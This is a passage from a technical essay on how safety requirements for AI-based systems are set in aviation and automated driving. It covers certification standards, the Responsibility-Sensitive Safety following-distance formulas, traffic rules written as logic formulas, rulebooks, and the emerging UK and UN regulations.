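The rules are furthest along for systems that keep the pilot. EASA's guidance paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works alongside them (Level 2). It puts the landing display in the lowest class because the display gives the pilot information without suggesting what to do. Connecting the system to an autopilot would move it to Level 2 or higher. The paper is not binding, but EASA is turning it into formal rules in two steps. The first step is general requirements for trustworthy AI, and the second is changes for each field of aviation. EASA opened a consultation on the first step in November 2025.

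SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing the industry standard for developing learned components, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and includes manufacturers, regulators and universities. It published a list of concerns in 2021 and definitions in 2024. In August 2025, the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It also put a seventh draft out for open consultation (Unmanned Airspace, *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*). A published standard becomes an approved route to certification only if regulators accept it. EASA, for example, had not accepted an existing standard for guarding complex functions on unmanned aircraft when Cima and colleagues wrote.

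The car industry has had a comparable document, ISO/PAS 8800, since December 2024. It describes how to develop and argue for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and supplements older standards on faulty electronics and on hazards that arise without a fault. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard.

Cars have no equivalent of aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to set and justify their own targets. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, which at 30 mph is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that. The target would then be between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about as strict as the limit for an airliner.

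## Stating what a whole car should do

A target such as 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour limits how often a car may fail, but testers can't check it on a single drive. To judge a single drive, they need a requirement on how the car behaves. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues argued that "in many if not most cases" it is easier to write such a requirement for the whole system than for the learned part. To test the learned part, testers could use an approximate specification that software infers from examples of behaviour.

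Their example, which they call "straightforward" to specify, is the minimum-distance rule given earlier for the emergency brake, **G** (moving ⇒ *d* > 5).

The formula leaves out a lot, even in simple cases. A car that never leaves its parking space always satisfies it. So does a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) 6 m behind a lorry, although it would reach the lorry's bumper in only 0.3 s if the lorry stopped dead. And if another driver cuts in 4 m ahead, the car violates the formula even if it was driving correctly.

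A second requirement, to make progress, could rule out the parked car. The other two cases depend on what other drivers do, which Seshia and colleagues partly anticipated. They recommend working out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee the requirement, and having the car check those assumptions as it drives. One such assumption is that the lorry will not brake harder than 8 m/s².

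### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built a specification from such assumptions. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They start with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. No action it takes can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. They therefore replace the requirement "never be in an accident" with "never cause an accident".

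Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules, which in plain words are:

- Do not run into the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way. For example, a green light does not entitle a car to hit one that is stuck in the junction.
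- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap, *D*. It assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car speeds up until it responds:

*D* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, accelerates by at most *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, *D* is zero.

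Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 m.

When the gap falls below *D*, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. Once *ρ* has passed, it brakes at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car with an unsafe gap must not set off. The proof that the rear car never hits the car in front works much like the invariants for lane keeping. The gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and *D* is large enough that the proper response, begun at that moment, prevents the collision.

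This handles two of the three cases above. The car 6 m behind the lorry now violates the rule, and a driver who cuts in too closely is at fault, though the car behind must still respond. It does not handle the parked car, which satisfies RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the rules to be "useful", so that cars don't block traffic by driving too defensively, but the formula doesn't require this and leaves it as an aim for whoever chooses the numbers.

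### How much depends on the assumed numbers

Changing one assumption at a time, with both cars still at 20 m/s, gives:

| Assumptions | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s², front car at up to 8 m/s², response in 0.5 s | 22 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 40 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 36 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 14 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 47 m |

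All five rows come from the same formula and proof. With cars 4.5 m long, one lane carries about 2,700 cars an hour at gaps of 22 m and about 1,600 at 40 m, so the choice of numbers also affects everyone else on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this choice involves a tradeoff between safety and traffic flow, and argue that regulators should make it.

Choosing *b* also commits the car to braking that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe. A car that follows at 22 m must then brake at 6 m/s², and passengers may prefer the gentler braking that a gap of 40 m allows.

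### From the following rule to a detector

The formula lets a tester calculate how a detector's errors affect the safe gap, which "do not hit anything" does not. If a car aims to follow at exactly 22 m and perception overestimates the gap by 2 m, the car is 2 m too close. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but perception reports 20 m/s, the safe gap is almost 27 m and the car is nearly 5 m too close. Underestimating the front car's speed only makes the car stay farther back than it needs to. A tester could therefore set a tighter limit on overestimates than on underestimates, as with the perception contracts.

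The response time limits how long a run of misses can last. If the planner and brakes use 0.3 s of the 0.5 s response time, perception has 0.2 s, or two frames at 10 frames a second, to detect that the car in front is braking. A run of misses that lengthens the response time to 1 s raises the safe gap from 22 m to 36 m. The developers can choose between a detector with shorter runs of misses and a car that follows at a greater distance.

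Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the bolder claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate a car's sensing to 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour, if at least two independent subsystems can detect every object. The landing studies have shown how hard it is to establish that independence. The proof about following distance does not depend on this claim, because it covers only the car's decisions and assumes that the car's hardware and software work without error.

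### Objections to RSS

A car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops within a metre or two, far more sharply than it would by braking at 8 m/s². The car behind it may then crash even though it kept the gap that RSS requires. The usual reply is that some situations are too rare to plan for, and that a rule covering all of them would bring traffic to a halt. This is reasonable, but the proof then excludes part of what people want from a safe car. Estimating the size of that part requires data on how often drivers brake harder than *B*.

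Road conditions cause more trouble because they vary widely. Suppose the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the car in front has reached dry tarmac and can brake at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the safe gap is 206 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that such variation makes it hard to guarantee safety and still let the car drive normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had suggested different numbers for wet roads, ice and snow. The 2019 paper divides the operational design domain (ODD) into small slices, each with its own numbers. It is then uncertain whether the car has picked the right slice for the road it is on. Perception must also recognise ice, and a mistake there can change the safe gap by far more than a 2 m error in measuring the gap.

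RSS also has a sharp threshold. At 22.1 m it doesn't restrict the car, but at 21.9 m it requires the car to prepare to brake hard. A careful human driver would slow down well before that. If the measured gap fluctuates by half a metre, a car driving right at the limit will brake repeatedly for no good reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't specify how a car should implement the rules, so developers can add a margin and have the car slow down gradually within it. RSS is better understood as a minimum that a tester can check than as a description of good driving.

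Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, similarly presents RSS as less about how to drive than about breaking safety down into "concrete and checkable conditions". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS rule for following another car and the rule for two cars that meet head-on in a narrow road. In the head-on case, both cars have to brake, so the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. If each car is travelling at 10 m/s, takes 0.5 s to respond and brakes at 4 m/s², they need a gap of about 41 m.

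Rules for pedestrians need still more assumptions. In one of Mobileye's examples, a pedestrian stands in a residential street, takes 0.5 s to respond, and accelerates and brakes at no more than 2 m/s². She can therefore move up to 50 cm in any direction before she stops, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where she has a red light, the car may drive as if she will stay on the pavement. But if she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, whoever has priority. This rule applied to Uber's car in Tempe, since the pedestrian was already in the road when the car detected her 107 m ahead.

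### Traffic law as formulas

RSS covers collisions, but a car must also obey traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) calls traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". It translates the rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic, the family of formal languages that includes STL, and evaluates the result on public recordings of traffic.

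Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, shows what such a translation involves. As a rule, a driver must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. The driver in front must not brake hard without a compelling reason. One possible formalisation is:

**G** ((ahead ∧ not **O**≤3s cut-in) ⇒ gap ≥ *D*)

**G** (hard braking ⇒ reason)

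**O**≤3s means "at some time in the last 3 seconds". The first formula therefore requires a gap of at least *D* to any vehicle ahead, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The second allows hard braking only when there is a reason for it. Several terms in the law are vague, and someone has to give each of them a precise meaning:

| Words in the law | Term in the formulas | What someone has to decide |
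|---|---|---|
| the vehicle ahead | ahead | whether a motorcycle riding between two lanes counts |
| as a rule | no cut-in in the last 3 s | which exceptions apply, and for how long |
| brakes suddenly | *B*, inside *D* | how hard the front vehicle might brake |
| able to stop | *b* and *ρ*, inside *D* | how quickly and how hard the car will brake |
| hard | hard braking | the deceleration at which braking becomes hard |
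| compelling reason | reason | whether a cat counts, or a cardboard box |

The rule also has to be written in a logic that can express durations, such as the 3 seconds here. Metric temporal logic and STL can do this, but linear temporal logic is unsuitable, according to *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses language models to translate traffic rules into formulas. A language model can speed up the translation, but the courts are still the best source for what "compelling" means.

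Even so, Seshia and colleagues' claim holds in a modified form. "Cut-in" and "reason" are hard to define, but they describe traffic conditions, so lawyers and engineers can use a diagram to debate their definitions. Nobody could debate in that way which of several million pixel values make up a pedestrian.

Under the second formula, a false detection can also lead to a legal violation. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian who does not exist and the car brakes hard. The car had a reason to brake according to its own estimate, but the braking is a violation if the tester evaluates the formula on ground truth. A requirement on hard braking therefore limits how often the detector may report nonexistent objects in the car's path for long enough to trigger hard braking. RSS alone would not set that limit, because it makes the car behind responsible for avoiding a collision.

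Rules can also contradict each other. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) separates the spatial part of each rule from its timing and turns the rules into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It suggests running several rules together to find combinations that no car could obey. Such conflicts are to be expected because the aims of the law also conflict. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the StVO is meant to ensure both the safety and the ease of traffic, which forces drivers to make trade-offs. Sometimes only a court can decide afterwards whether a driver made the right trade-off.

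### Rulebooks

A car that never crosses a solid center line may wait for hours behind a van parked in its lane.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a way to specify such choices. They used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car supplier Aptiv. Each rule gives a drive a number for how badly the drive violates it, and the rulebook ranks the rules by priority. A lower rule matters only when the higher ones do not settle the choice.

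For the van, assume three rules: keep at least 1 m from other vehicles, do not cross the solid line, and do not be late. The car has three options:

| Option | Shortfall in clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 300 s |
| Pass with 1.5 m to spare | 0 | 4 s | 5 s |
| Squeeze past with 0.4 m to spare | 0.6 m | 2 s | 5 s |

Clearance ranks highest, so the car never squeezes past. It waits if not crossing the line ranks above avoiding delay, and crosses the line to pass with 1.5 m of clearance if avoiding delay ranks higher.

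Neither order works in every case. If delay ranks higher, the car would also cross a solid line to overtake a tractor and save five seconds, because even a small violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. One solution is to count only delay beyond 60 s. The car would then pass the van but stay behind a tractor that delays it by only 20 s. The 60 s threshold is another assumed number, like the braking rates in RSS.

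A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules may also be equivalent or incomparable, in which case neither has priority. If the rules about the line and delay were incomparable, waiting and passing would both be acceptable, and a tester could not fail the car for either. Leaving rules incomparable is useful where people disagree, but a rulebook with many incomparable rules excludes very little. Censi and colleagues also work out which later changes preserve the constraints already in a rulebook. For example, a new rule added at the bottom can affect only choices that the existing rules leave open.

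Writing the ranking down lets people review it before the car drives. Waymo's school-bus recall corrected a ranking of this kind, between staying stopped and staying out of the way. A rulebook would not necessarily have prevented the utility-pole collision, because the ranking may have been fine in that case and the score that fed into it was wrong.

The van example adds two requirements to test in the perception system. The system must distinguish a parked vehicle from one waiting in a queue, or the car may drive down the wrong side of the road past a line of traffic. A detector that reports "stationary van" in both cases fails this requirement, even though it would score perfectly on class and position. The system must also detect oncoming traffic from far enough away. If passing takes 4 s, with the car travelling at 5 m/s and oncoming traffic at 15 m/s, an oncoming car that starts 80 m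 away can still meet it on the wrong side of the line.

Some laws include their own exceptions. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph or less. A car that estimates a cyclist's speed as 9 mph when it is actually 11 mph could therefore break the law by crossing the line to overtake.

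### Britain: the careful and competent driver

Legislators have mostly compared the car with a good human driver instead of using formulas. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car must be able to travel safely and legally, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must publish a statement of safety principles that aims for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

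The statement is still a draft. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation document, proposes ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early, and driving predictably. The consultation ended on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

The draft has no numerical target. The government considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that small trials could not provide enough data to test this. It also found problems with the benchmark, since risk differs between types of road and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Crash statistics would also arrive only after the decision to allow the car on the road.

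The draft therefore relies on behaviour that an assessor can observe. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing cars with drivers good enough to start training as examiners. The consultation document assumes that cars that behave like careful and competent drivers will, collectively, be as safe as those drivers. This is similar to inferring a crash rate from a detector's score. A car can behave well throughout an assessment and still have a fault that shows only in rare conditions, as Waymo's did with the pole.

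A component's tester can take a list of tasks from the principles, but not error rates. For example, perception must handle temporary roadworks, instructions from the emergency services, and changes in weather. One principle also rules out a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users. A single recall figure for all pedestrians can't show whether a detector meets this principle. The tester would have to measure misses separately for children, wheelchair users, cyclists and others, then work out how much each difference adds to the risk of a crash.

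### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules cover systems that do all of the driving within their ODD, including ones that may prompt a person to take over.

The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions with nearly the same technical content, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. It is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other is a template for countries such as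 the United States and China, which decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

The central requirement in the January draft of the template is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", as quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. The system must also detect and respond to objects and events relevant to driving, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. US safety standards, by contrast, must by law be specific and objective.

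Instead, manufacturers must present a safety case arguing that their system is free of unreasonable risk, and monitor their cars in use. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely on these more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The general standard is again a competent and careful human driver. A proposed text for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and neither approach is presumed to be better.

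This arguably lets manufacturers decide how their own cars are judged, though an authority can reject a weak safety case if it has the expertise to recognise one. A fixed set of tests would also have weaknesses, because developers could tune a car to pass them and no list covers every road.

Researchers have tried to put numbers on competent driving. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Researchers then look for the acceptable range of a quantity such as the distance to another road user. Doing this for every kind of scenario and every European driving culture would be a very large project.

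If such ranges existed, someone testing a component could use them directly. Suppose assessors accept any gap of at least 1.5 m when a car passes a cyclist, and the car aims for 1.8 m. The tester could then allow perception and steering errors to reduce the gap by up to 0.3 m in total.

Without them, the tester has to start from the word "relevant". A manufacturer has to argue which objects matter in which situations, and can use a safety case to include the detector's error rates in that argument. The template by Salay and colleagues, which uses hazardous patterns of misperception, shows one possible form of this argument. "Cause" also needs a definition, and the fault rules of RSS are one candidate.

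### Comparison with human crash rates

A crash rate gives a tester a number to start from. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) distinguishes three levels of injury and requires the system to improve on the human drivers' rate at each level by a chosen safety factor. For injuries of the second level or worse, it uses a human rate of 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

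Suppose the developers choose a safety factor of 10 and allow missed vehicles to account for a tenth of the remaining risk. Missed vehicles may then cause at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour. If the car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 10 hours, a miss must lead to such an injury in no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of these approaches, or about one in 67 million. The bound that Salay and colleagues calculated for PointPillars, one crash in 10,000 approaches, is more than 6,000 times higher, although not every crash would injure someone.

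This is the most specific of the three derivations, but much of it depends on choices. The developers could equally have assigned half of the risk to missed vehicles, which would have made the limit five times looser. The frequency of stopped vehicles depends on where the car drives. Testing the result directly would also take an enormous number of hours, as it does in aviation.

The comparison is easier for a fleet already on the road. Waymo's own research, which the British consultation cites, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims, using Waymo's data for 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

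These large differences are good evidence that the cars were safer than average human drivers where they operated. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. The British draft would require comparisons with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers. Their crash rate is harder to measure because crash records do not reliably separate them from other drivers.

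A crash rate also combines the effects of every component, so it can be very low even when one component has a serious fault. When Waymo recalled its software over school bus violations, it knew of no collisions that had resulted, so a comparison of crash rates would not have counted any of the violations.
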